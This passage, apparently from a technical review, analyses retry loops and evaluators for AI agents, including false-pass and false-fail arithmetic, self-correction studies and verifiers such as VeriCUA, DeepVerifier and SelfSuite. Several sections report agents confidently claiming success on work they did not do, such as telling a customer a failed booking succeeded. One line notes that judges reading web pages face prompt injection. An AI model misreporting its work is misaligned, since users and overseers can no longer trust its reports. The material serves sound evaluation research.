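The loss in the second and third cases comes from throwing away good first attempts. A *keep-best rule* prevents most of it by letting a later attempt replace an earlier one only if the evaluator scores it clearly higher. With pass or fail verdicts, a retry replaces the rejected first attempt only if the retry passes. Otherwise the program keeps the first attempt.

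A repair now requires the evaluator to recognise the new success, which happens with probability 1 − b. Spoiling a success requires two errors in a row, a false fail on the first attempt and a false pass on the second. The gain becomes

gain = (1 − p)(1 − a)q(1 − b) − pb(1 − s)a.

For the three agents above, that is +7.0, +5.5 and +0.8 points. With these error rates, the rule prevents a fifth of the repairs and four fifths of the damage, which turns both losses into gains.

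The formula treats the two verdicts as independent, but real judges tend to repeat their errors. Some repeated errors do little harm. If a script rejects every correct solution to a task because it doesn't allow for the agent's route, the program keeps the first attempt, which was right. But if retries are wrong in a way the evaluator tends to accept, such as ending with a confident but false report, the rule would replace a success with a failure much more often than the formula predicts.

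The rule also works only if the program can go back to the first attempt. Saving an old version of code or an essay is easy. But in a database or a live account, the second attempt acts on whatever the first one left behind, so the program would need a snapshot to restore. Without one, it is safer to check the state before retrying.

*CyberCorrect* (2026) describes a looser version of the rule for written answers. The program goes back to the previous answer if a correction raises the error score by more than 0.1, so a new answer that scores about the same as the old one replaces it. If the model alternates between two answers, the program takes the version with the lowest error score. It stops after three rounds at most. A stricter rule, which keeps the old answer unless the new one is clearly better, suits an agent that is usually right the first time.

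Another approach is to limit false fails directly. *E-valuator* (2025) presents a method that scores an agent's actions as they happen and keeps the chance of flagging a successful trajectory below a chosen level. If that level is 5 percent, a single retry can spoil at most 5 percent of the agent's successes, even if every retry fails. This limit is likely to increase the number of false passes.

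### Retrying until something passes

Many loops run until the evaluator accepts an attempt. Suppose there is no limit on attempts, each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, and the evaluator accepts wrong attempts at a constant rate *a* and rejects right ones at a constant rate *b*. The share of accepted results that are right is then the evaluator's precision on a single attempt, p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]. More attempts raise the chance of getting an accepted result, but not the chance that an accepted result is right. With both error rates at 20 percent, an agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time needs 1.8 attempts on average, and 86 percent of its accepted results are right. An agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time needs 3.1 attempts on average, and only half of its accepted results are right.

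Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* to predict how much a verifier will help. They define *verifier gain* as the verifier's precision minus the success rate of the model solving the problems. They tested the prediction on all 144 pairings of 12 models as solver and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains tracked the measured ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

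A stricter acceptance test raises the ceiling. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out the exact error and cost when an attempt must pass *t* independent checks. In the notation used here, the odds that an accepted result is wrong are

[(1 − p) / p] × [a / (1 − b)]^t.

For the agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time, requiring two checks to pass instead of one raises the share of right results from 50 to 80 percent, and requiring a third raises it to 94 percent. The average number of attempts rises from 3.1 with one check to 6.3 with two and 9.2 with three. If the program runs every check on every attempt, the total number of checks rises from about 3 with one check per attempt to 28 with three. These improvements depend on the checks being independent, and Mohammadi's repeated runs showed that asking one judge several times doesn't make them so. Combining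 a rule-based check with a model judge may come closer to independence.

Unlimited retrying is also worse than the formula implies because real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90 percent of attempts at easy tasks and 10 percent of attempts at hard ones, with equal numbers of each and the same 20 percent error rates. On first attempts, the evaluator's precision is 80 percent. If the program retries every task until something passes, 97 percent of the easy tasks but only 31 percent of the hard ones end up correct, for an overall rate of 64 percent. The easy tasks pass quickly, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where most passes are false.

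Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They had models write programs for a standard set of problems, used the original tests as the evaluator, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

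They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty between 0 and 8, and did not count computing. When the penalty was above 0, the best number of attempts was often below 10. It could be zero for a weak model whose penalties outweighed the value of its successes. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, the loop should likewise stop after two attempts if the penalty for a false pass equals the value of a success, because nearly 90 percent of the remaining tasks are hard. People wrote the tests in this study, so the best stopping point may differ for a language-model judge.

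Retries also become less productive because agents run out of new approaches. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), agents had solved about 62 percent of their tasks after one attempt, 70 percent after two, 75 percent after three and 79 percent after five. The second attempt solved about a fifth of the tasks left after the first, while the fourth and fifth together solved about a sixth of those left after the third. By then the agents were mostly reusing earlier sequences of tool calls with small changes.

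### Reflexion with model evaluators on WebArena

In their main retry experiment, Pan and colleagues used their judges as the evaluator in Reflexion. The agent, built on GPT-4, solved 15.6 percent of WebArena's 812 tasks on its first attempt and could then reflect and retry up to three times. Retrying with the judge that combined a captioner and Mixtral raised the success rate to about 18 percent, a relative gain of 16 percent. GPT-4V as the judge raised it to about 20 percent, a relative gain of 29 percent. They also ran the loop with WebArena's own test scripts as the evaluator. They treat that result as an upper bound because the same scripts produced the final scores, so the evaluator's verdicts always matched them.

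These judges made many mistakes, and Pan and colleagues considered false fails especially harmful, yet the loop still helped because the agent's success rate was low. Out of 100 tasks, it had about 84 failures to repair and only 16 successes to lose. If the judge wrongly failed 20 percent of the successes, one retry would have lost at most about three of them. If it also wrongly passed 20 percent of the failures, the agent would have had to fix only about 5 percent of the failures it retried to break even. A much stronger agent with the same judge and the same trouble repeating its successes would probably have done worse by retrying.

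The result is now mainly of historical interest, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reflections. Pan and colleagues compared different evaluators but, unlike Shinn and colleagues in ALFWorld, did not test extra attempts without reflections. WebArena's scripts also reject many successful runs, so in some of the apparent repairs, the agent may have already done the task before a later attempt happened to satisfy the script.

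### Self-correction without an outside check

An agent with no separate evaluator must decide for itself whether to change its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on questions with known answers. A model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the program used the true answer to stop as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model relied only on its own review. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

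| Model and dataset | First answer | With true answers | Own review, one round | Own review, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

The gains with true answers are weaker evidence of self-correction than they seem. The program never asks the model to revise a correct answer, so false fails are impossible and the score cannot go down. On a multiple-choice test such as CommonSenseQA, the score can even go up by guessing, because each "wrong" rules out an option. Renze and Guven (2024) report in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* that reflection helped all nine models they tested on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but they too retried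 only the questions the model got wrong. Their experiment therefore measures *q* but not how often reflection would spoil a correct answer.

Huang and colleagues found that when a model reviews its work without the true answers, the key difficulty is keeping it from changing right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4's results on GSM8K show how little room a strong model has to improve. It got 191 of 200 problems right at first and 183 after one round of review. As Reitich points out, review could have corrected at most the nine wrong answers, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. The totals do not show the exact number. To find out how many failures its loop repairs and how many it introduces, a team has to log the result of each task before and after the retry.

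*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4 as its own judge with *sound* checkers, programs that accept every correct solution and no others. The tasks were the Game of 24 (combine four numbers to make 24), colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, planning how to stack blocks, and the block task with its vocabulary disguised. The study used 100 problems of each type and allowed up to 15 rounds. All figures are percentages, and the last column comes from a separate test of GPT-4 as a judge.

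| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as judge | Sound checker, pass or fail | Sound checker, 15 fresh attempts | GPT-4's false-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 | 95.8 |
| Blocks | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 | 15.5 |
| Disguised blocks | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 97.1 |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 had a false-pass rate of only 6.5 percent, but it rejected nearly every correct colouring. The model then replaced those colourings with worse ones and ended with 2 percent of the problems solved. On the ordinary block task, GPT-4 rejected far fewer good plans, and self-judging raised the score by 15 points. That exception fits the formula, even though the task had the highest false-pass rate of the four, at 18.6 percent.

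The column for fresh attempts comes from a loop in which GPT-4 received the same prompt every time, with no feedback and no record of its earlier answers. This loop did about as well as the one with feedback, and Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. The results on the ordinary block task only partly support that conclusion. Pointing out the first error in each plan raised the score on that task from 60 to 87 percent, well above the 72 percent that GPT-4 reached with 25 fresh attempts. Detailed feedback can evidently help when it is correct and the model can use it.

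### What newer models change

The models in those experiments are very old, but later models show the same trade-off. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their own answers without new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning.

Two of Zhang's results on GSM8K show how much the effect of revision depends on a model's starting accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4 percent. Revision spoiled 19 percent of its correct answers but repaired 35 percent of its wrong ones, raising accuracy by 25.5 points. A model that started at 90 percent with the same two rates would lose about 14 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 of 1,319 answers right. Revision spoiled only 2.5 percent of its correct answers and repaired 27 percent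 of its wrong ones, but it had so few wrong answers to repair that it ended slightly worse off, with 31 spoiled and 27 repaired. About half of its first responses had hit a length limit, so it might do better with a higher limit.

More rounds of revision don't solve this. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula in which accuracy approaches a fixed level, with the remaining distance shrinking by the same factor each round. The retry formula leads to the same behaviour if the program re-evaluates its current answer in every round, even after a pass. The level is then

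(1 − a)q / [(1 − a)q + b(1 − s)],

which is 80 percent for the first and third of the invented agents and 57 percent for the second. An agent that starts below its level climbs towards it, and an agent that starts above it sinks. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, turn the same break-even condition into a stopping rule, under which the program revises again only while the expected repairs outnumber the expected losses.

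For the strongest models, revision without outside information may have little effect. In *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points and introduced errors at a rate of about 0.2 percent, while o4-mini's accuracy did not change. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model has less to gain from checking its work again if it already did so while solving the problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73 percent of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

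In the same study of 37 models and nine sets of problems, models gained most from a verifier of a different family and least from verifying their own solutions. Better solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. This is a reason to take a retry loop's judge from another model family, but not a conclusive one. Wang and colleagues found no systematic leniency of this kind when they tested judges on phone trajectories, and Lu and colleagues' problems were single questions rather than long tasks.

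Loops that bring in outside information still produce large gains. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translate reasoning problems into logic programs that a solver can run, then revise the programs. Revision raised average accuracy from 54.6 percent to 78.0 percent. DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model, needed more than five revisions on average, and the reasoning models made better use of the loop.

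Checking answers with a current model can also help when each step of a task depends on the one before. Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each problem used an earlier answer. When the model solved a whole chain in one call, it got the final answer right in 65 of 70 chains. When it went step by step, with a model verifier accepting or rejecting each answer, it got all 70 right. The verifier may not account for all of the improvement, because the prompts in that run also contained only the earlier answers that each problem needed. A step-by-step run that showed the model the full history got 67 right.

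## Combining rules with model judgement

Newer evaluators divide the work between code and a language model. In some, the model writes the checks and code runs them. In others, the model inspects the environment before giving a verdict. Still others have the model write a set of judges in advance, which the program applies unchanged to every task.

### Tests the agent writes for itself

A coding agent can write its own rules as unit tests, each of which calls a function on one input and compares the result with an expected output. In Reflexion's coding experiments, Shinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write the tests from the problem description. They discarded any tests that were not valid code and kept at most six. If a solution failed any of the remaining tests, the agent reflected and tried again. The benchmark's own tests scored only the agent's final submission.

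| Problem set | One answer | Own tests and reflection | Share of passing programs that were wrong | Share of failing programs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, 50 hard problems in Rust | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

HumanEval and MBPP are both sets of short programming problems, and GPT-4 started with the same score on the Python versions of both. The loop raised its score on HumanEval but lowered it on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong programs that passed the agent's tests. They report false-positive rates of 1.4 percent on HumanEval and 16.3 percent on MBPP, but these figures are the shares of passing programs that were wrong, or one minus the precision. The share of wrong programs that passed differs even more. If the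 figures describe first attempts, about 80 percent of which were right, the tests accepted about 5 percent of the wrong programs on HumanEval and about 70 percent on MBPP.

Unless it was chance variation between runs, the drop below the baseline on MBPP must have come from correct programs that failed a faulty test and that the agent then changed. False passes can't explain the drop, because when a wrong program passes, the agent submits what it would have submitted without a loop. On the same assumption about first attempts, out of every 100 MBPP problems the agent would have had about 6 wrong programs to repair and 9 correct ones it could break, compared with 19 and 13 on HumanEval.

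If the agent misreads the problem description, it can write the same mistake into both the program and its tests, and the program will pass.

The drop to 52 percent without tests on the 50 Rust problems comes from an experiment in which Shinn and colleagues tried the tests and the reflections separately:

| Agent writes tests | Agent writes reflections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
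| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Neither tests nor reflections helped alone. With tests but no reflections, the agent saw which tests had failed and what the compiler reported, but its changes did not fix the errors. It apparently had to put the cause into words first. Using both solved only four more problems, each worth two points. A much weaker open model, StarChat-beta, solved 26 percent of the HumanEval Python problems with or without Reflexion.

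These experiments are old, and current models write far better programs and tests. But the figures still show that the same method can produce reliable checks on one set of problems and poor checks on another that looks similar.

### Scripts for phones and desktops

Checking an agent's result is harder than unit testing a function, which returns its result directly. An agent that changes a phone's settings or saves a file leaves the result somewhere on the device, and whoever writes the check has to know where.

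In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can write such checks without inspecting the application first. The model wrote one script for each task, with full access to the device and a general description of it, and the program ran the script once. Across three benchmarks, the scripts agreed with the reference labels more often than a vision model that saw only the final screenshot, but they still accepted 17 to 26 percent of the failed runs. They did worst at catching false reports of success on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific software, where they sometimes looked for the result in the wrong place. The obvious improvement is to let the model open the application and find out where it keeps its data before writing the script, as a person would.

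### Looking before judging

VAGEN, the judge built by Cui and colleagues, starts with the evidence that takes the least work to check: the task, the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and reasoning so that false claims in them can't mislead the judge. If this evidence is clear, the judge gives its verdict. Otherwise it can open earlier screenshots. If those don't settle the question, it can run shell commands or Python code, or operate the computer with mouse and keyboard. To check whether an agent bought a book, for example, it opens the shop's order page.

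Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with other judges on OSWorld-Verified, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They checked the verdicts against human labels because their audit had shown that the benchmark's scripts reject many good runs. VAGEN was right on 92.9 percent of the runs, compared with 84.7 percent for a judge that read the full list of actions and the last 15 screenshots. The precision and recall figures imply that VAGEN accepted about 11 percent of failed runs and rejected about 5 percent of successful ones, while the other judge accepted about 24 percent and rejected about 10 percent.

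Most of the advantage came from access to the environment. Without the three tools for interacting with the computer, the judge's accuracy against the scripts' labels fell from 83.1 to 78.5 percent. The judge that only read the record scored 78.1 percent. Removing only the mouse and keyboard lowered accuracy to 79.4 percent, while removing only the shell and Python lowered it to 82.0 percent. The mouse and keyboard may have mattered more because the state of many desktop programs is easier to see on a screen than in a file.

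VAGEN also beat ProRe, an earlier judge that probes the environment but chooses its probes without seeing the full trajectory. ProRe judged 87.3 percent of the desktop runs correctly. The gap was smaller on AndroidWorld, where VAGEN was right on 93.1 percent of runs and ProRe on 91.4 percent, probably because phone apps are simpler and ProRe is less likely to choose a bad probe.

A judge that operates the computer could change the thing it is checking or click a button that places another order. When Cui and colleagues ran VAGEN several times on the same machine, they told it not to write files or change settings. It still became more accurate with repeated votes, which suggests that checking rarely requires changes.

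### Rules for the evidence: VeriCUA

VeriCUA, the evaluator that Sun and colleagues propose, only reads from the environment and puts fixed rules between what the model finds and the verdict. After an agent has finished a task, it works as follows:

1. The model inspects the device and notes the installed apps, the relevant folders and the structure of any databases.
2. It writes a rubric of requirements and marks each as hard or soft. A hard requirement must come from the user's instruction. What the model found on the device helps it decide where to look, but can't add a new condition for success.
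3. For each hard requirement, the model writes checks that look in different places where possible. A check is a list of queries with a condition on their results. Code runs the queries, which must come from a fixed list of read-only commands, and either code or a model tests the condition.
4. Fixed rules combine the results. One confirmation from stored data, such as a file or a database, is enough to mark a requirement as met. Marking it as unmet takes two separate refutations. The agent's own statement that it has finished doesn't count as confirmation.

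VeriCUA passes a run if every hard requirement is met and fails it if any is unmet. Otherwise it *abstains*, giving no verdict.

Two AndroidWorld runs illustrate the benefit. In one, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three. The vision judge and the generated script both passed the run, but VeriCUA counted the new files in the phone's media store and failed it. In the other, the agent correctly filled a music player's queue. The vision judge and the script both failed the run, but VeriCUA read the queue from the player's database and passed it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, judges could not score a similar music task correctly because no screenshot showed the queue.

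The table gives the results when every evaluator used Gemini 3 Flash and abstentions counted as fails.

| Benchmark | Evaluator | False-pass rate | Successes accepted | Runs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Vision judge | 15.4% | 69.7% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 16.9% | 84.8% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Vision judge | 27.9% | 75.0% | 100% |
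| OSWorld | Generated script | 25.9% | 78.1% | 100% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | Vision judge | 24.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 21.7% | 72.5% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 60.0% | 70% |

The AndroidWorld result is the weakest evidence of the three because the evaluators differ by only a handful of runs. The published precision and recall are consistent with a set of 74 runs with 41 failures. Of those failures, VeriCUA accepted 3, the vision judge 6 and the scripts 8. These counts give rates of 7, 15 and 20 percent, which differ slightly from those in the table. On OSWorld, VeriCUA accepted 28 of about 200 failed runs, compared with 56 for the vision judge and 52 for the scripts. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 28 to errors in the benchmark's labels.

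Reading stored data mainly helped VeriCUA reach a verdict on more runs. When Sun and colleagues limited it to screen evidence on AndroidWorld, it reached a verdict on only 45 percent of the runs and accepted 57.6 percent of the successful runs. The number of false passes stayed at 3.

### What a retry loop can do with an abstention

Counting every abstention as a fail makes VeriCUA look worse at recognising success than it is. Across the three benchmarks, it didn't accept 66 successful runs. The published figures imply that it abstained on about 59 of them and wrongly marked about 7 as fails. On AndroidWorld, none of its fail verdicts was wrong.

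An agent that often can't repeat its successes could retry only after a definite fail, and keep its first attempt or ask a person after an abstention. By the same arithmetic, it would retry about two thirds of its failures while risking very few successes. Sun and colleagues measured only the verdicts and didn't test an agent that retries this way, so this benefit is a prediction.

Allowing abstentions also makes it easier to combine several passes. In one test, Sun and colleagues kept whatever verdict the passes reached and abstained only if two passes contradicted each other. Majority voting, with abstentions counted as fails, produced more wrong fails. Adding a pass that examined screenshots helped more than repeating a pass that read only code and structured data. Earlier results on repeated votes suggest that this is because a judge tends to make the same mistake when it looks at the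 same evidence again.

VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per phone task, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for a generated script. This is slow when a user is waiting, but it may be little compared with the time and tokens needed to repeat a long task.

### Where extra checking does not help

Being able to gather evidence helps a judge only when more evidence is available. Sun and colleagues also ran VeriCUA on recorded trajectories, where it could examine the screenshots and actions but had no device to query. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 human-labelled recordings, VeriCUA was right on 87.2 percent and used about 350,000 tokens per recording. The benchmark's own judge, which makes a single call to the same model, was right on 87.0 percent.

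On the 284 hardest recordings, its accuracy was 70.4 percent, against 57.0 percent for the single call. The gap was much smaller in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, which was 68.3 against 65.2 percent. A single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.7 percent on both measures. For recordings, then, paying for a better model may work as well as giving a cheaper one more steps.

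*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern across a much wider group of systems. It defines an *agent-as-a-judge* as an evaluator that carries out specific checks and uses the findings in its verdict. Adding role names to a prompt or taking several votes isn't enough to qualify. The survey compares five such judges with three ordinary reasoning models on benchmarks that involve picking the better of two written answers, and finds no consistent advantage for the agent judges.

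On JudgeBench, the best of the five judges, TIR-Judge, which can run code, scored 66.7 percent, while the ordinary models scored between 64.6 and 67.7. The other four judges scored between 44.8 and 51.9 percent, about the same as guessing. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge scored 83.7 percent, against 73.9 for the best ordinary model. The systems use different underlying models and training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the tools. The survey also acknowledges that a judge has little to investigate when comparing two finished answers. The results are more relevant to judging chat answers than to judging agents that leave files and bookings behind.

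Extra steps also give the judge more ways to fail. The survey lists three: the judge can plan to check the wrong claim, find search results that give weak support, or misread tool output. Its verdict can then look well supported even though the investigation went wrong. A judge that opens files and web pages can also encounter *prompt injection*, text written to make a model follow someone else's instructions. Such a judge needs limited permissions for the same reasons as the agent it checks.

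### Checking a research answer on the web

A research agent, which searches the web and reports an answer, usually leaves no changed database to inspect, so the evidence is in the sources. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang et al., 2026) describes DeepVerifier, a judge that looks for that evidence by asking a few narrow questions.

DeepVerifier relies on a list of common agent errors. To build it, two annotators compared an agent's failed runs with human solutions and recorded 555 errors, which they sorted into five categories and thirteen subcategories. The most common errors concerned finding sources, such as relying on the wrong evidence or searching too generally. DeepVerifier summarises a new trajectory, looks for behaviour that matches the listed errors, and writes at most three questions, such as whether a cited page supports a claim. A second agent searches for the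 answers. A judge then scores the original answer from 1 to 4, and 3 or 4 counts as a pass.

Wan and colleagues compared this with two simpler versions on 90 web tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. They report precision and recall for rejecting wrong answers. The same results in terms of false passes and false fails are:

| Judge | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Correct verdicts |
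|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions, no search | 86% | 0% | 54 of 90 |
| Search, no targeted questions | 52% | 6% | 65 of 90 |
| DeepVerifier | 29% | 21% | 68 of 90 |

The judge without search caught only obvious failures. The judge that could search but had no targeted questions tended to solve the whole task again and repeat the agent's errors. DeepVerifier caught many more wrong answers, but it also rejected 10 of the 48 right ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall for rejections, was 73.2, against 61.5 for the judge without targeted questions. The gap is large even though DeepVerifier gave only three more correct verdicts, because F1 does not count right answers that were accepted.

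In a retry loop with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepVerifier's feedback raised accuracy on all of GAIA from about 52 percent to 60.1 percent in the fourth round, after which it fell to about 59 percent. Wan and colleagues attribute the peak to early rounds correcting many wrong answers and soon leaving few that could be corrected, while the judge kept rejecting some right answers, which the agent then changed. Stopping after three or four rounds would have avoided most of the loss, and keeping the best-scoring answer from any round might have too.

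Web tasks gained the most, about 12 points at their best round, while tasks that mainly involved files or reasoning gained less than 3. Some of the gain may come from the verifier's extra research rather than its judging, because the feedback could include the right answer if the verifier had found it while searching. A fair control would use the same number of searches on a fresh attempt.

### SelfSuite: a suite written in advance

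VeriCUA and DeepVerifier determine what to check each time they run. SelfSuite, the system presented in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026), does most of the design work once, before the agent starts. It gives the agent's own model a description of the environment, its policy document, a list of its tools and three sample tasks without answers. The model uses these to write an evaluation suite, which SelfSuite then freezes.

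A suite contains one to three judges. Each judge is a prompt that tests one criterion and returns a pass or fail, a score between 0 and 1, and a reason. The program combines the scores of the *soft judges* by taking their minimum, average or weighted average. If a *veto judge* fails an attempt, the attempt fails regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, it passes if the combined score reaches a threshold, typically between 0.85 and 0.99. For telecom support, for example, the model wrote one judge for the final result, one for the company's policy and one for whether the agent had run the right diagnostic steps.

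Each task then goes through the following loop:

1. The model writes a short brief that lists what the task requires, with a quotation from the instruction for each item. A second check removes items that the public materials don't support.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. The program runs read-only queries to see what changed and passes the results to the judges. This *state read-back* is only evidence, so it can't pass or fail the attempt by itself.
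4. The judges score the attempt, and code combines their scores.
5. If the attempt fails, the program turns the judges' reasons into one instruction and the agent tries once more.
6. A keep-best rule chooses which attempt to submit. One that passes beats one that fails. If neither passes, the second replaces the first only if its score is more than 0.30 higher.

Asgari and colleagues tested SelfSuite with GPT-5.5 in five repeats of 50 tasks each. Half the tasks came from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and half from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. The plain agent solved 76.4 percent of tasks, and SelfSuite, which used no labels, solved 82.4 percent. The 95 percent interval for the 6.0-point difference runs from −0.3 to +12.3. It narrowly includes zero, so this comparison alone doesn't rule out the possibility that SelfSuite has no effect.

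The result was clearer in a second set of runs, where SelfSuite scored 7.8 points above the plain agent (interval 0.6 to 15.1). Removing the second attempt lowered its score by 7.8 points (interval 3.5 to 12.1), which was its entire lead. Replacing the separate judges and the brief with one general critic made no measurable difference. The suite's elaborate structure may still help someone who has to inspect it, but there is little evidence that it made the agent more successful.

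On the τ² tasks, removing the retry lowered the score by 14.9 points. This probably overestimates the retry's effect, because SelfSuite led the plain agent by only 8.5 points on those tasks and each repeat contained just 18 or 19 of them. Comparing first attempts with submitted ones within the same run avoids most of this noise. The table shows this comparison for single runs with newly written suites.

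| Environment | Tasks the suite passed | First attempt correct | Submitted attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Retail | 64% | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| Telecom | 37% | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| AppWorld, standard tasks | 17% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

The suites were extremely strict. The airline suite passed 6 percent of the tasks when about two thirds were correct. The keep-best rule protected correct first attempts from these false fails, and no environment lost more than three of them. However, the strictness required more computing, since the agent repeated between 56 and 100 percent of the tasks. Asgari and colleagues did not compare the methods using equal amounts of computing.

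### Where the frozen suite falls short

On airline tasks, SelfSuite did about as well as the plain agents. In single runs on 50 tasks, it scored 66 percent with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, while the plain agents scored 64 and 68 percent respectively, a difference of one task in each case. ACE, a method that collects written lessons in a playbook, scored 70 percent with both models. Asgari and colleagues suggest that the airline's policy is so detailed that a slightly wrong judge or lesson does more harm than good.

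SelfSuite also adds less where the environment already gives the agent feedback. An AppWorld agent runs code and sees errors at once. In the matched runs on AppWorld, ACE reached 91.2 percent without labels and SelfSuite reached 86.4 percent. Both beat the plain agent's 78.4 percent, but ACE could learn from the results of the code without a suite of judges. In the second set of runs, removing SelfSuite's retry lowered AppWorld scores by only 1 to 3 points.

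Using the same model as agent and judge is a further weakness. With Claude Opus 4.8 on telecom tasks, the judges gave correct attempts no higher scores than incorrect ones. A judge that always chose the better of the two attempts would have added 18.4 points without any improvement in the agent.

### What a few labels add

A company that deploys an agent can usually have an expert grade a few early tasks. Asgari and colleagues tested how much such labels help by using ten per environment to adjust the suite. A program used six to propose dropping judges or combining their scores differently. It accepted the proposal only if the change improved agreement with the other four labels without adding false passes or false fails.

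The adjusted suites did better than newly written ones by 2.0 points (interval 0.2 to 3.8). The labels probably did not cause most of this gain, because they changed only one of the five suites, the retail suite, from which the program dropped the judge for policy. The gain was 3.2 points on AppWorld, where the program had kept both suites as written, and only 0.8 points on the τ² tasks, which include retail. The model wrote new suites for each repeat in the unlabelled runs, but the adjusted runs used the same suites throughout, so the difference may reflect luck in which suites the model wrote.

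Labels are still useful for finding out how a suite errs. In full deployments of the adjusted suites, the false-pass rate ranged from 13 percent on telecom to 53 percent on retail, while the false-fail rates were all between 23 and 26 percent. The retry added 4.6 points on telecom and 1.0 on retail, where the suite accepted about half of the failures and so left the agent few chances to repair them.

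Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, use more labels and use them to revise the rubric's text. Their method, RubricForge, starts from a general rubric. A judge scores trajectories whose real outcomes are known from the benchmark's state checks. A model then reads the cases the judge got wrong, along with the correct verdicts, and revises the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. After many rounds, the program freezes the rubric that agreed best with a separate set of labels. On τ-bench, this used 111 labelled trajectories and produced five criteria, including whether the user's request was completed and whether the tools ran without errors.

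On 62 test trajectories, the new rubric reduced false passes from 9 to 6 out of 52 failures. That is a third fewer, not about half as Quinn and colleagues describe it. In all three newly caught runs, the agent confidently reported work it hadn't done. In one, the booking tool returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. With only three verdicts changed, the improvement could easily be chance (p = 0.248). On WebShop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

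Both rubrics rejected 8 of the 10 successful runs. Quinn and colleagues argue that this matters less because a false fail "merely costs a retry", but that holds only if the agent can repeat its success or the program keeps the first attempt. The judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters that also served as the agent. A stronger model might make better use of the same rubric. The judge's explanations also need checking. For the failed booking, it cited successful authentication as the first criterion. An agent that took this as feedback might have asked the customer to log in again instead of correcting the payment.

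## Storing verdicts in the agent's memory

Unlike Reflexion, some agents carry what they learn over to later tasks, which lets them keep improving without changing the model's weights. The program scores each finished attempt, or *episode*, and stores either the full trajectory or a short lesson that a model draws from it. When a new task arrives, the program retrieves the most similar stored items and adds them to the agent's prompt.

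On a benchmark, the score can come from an answer key or a state check. A deployed agent usually has neither, so a language model, often the agent's own, has to judge which episodes succeeded.

### How a false pass spreads

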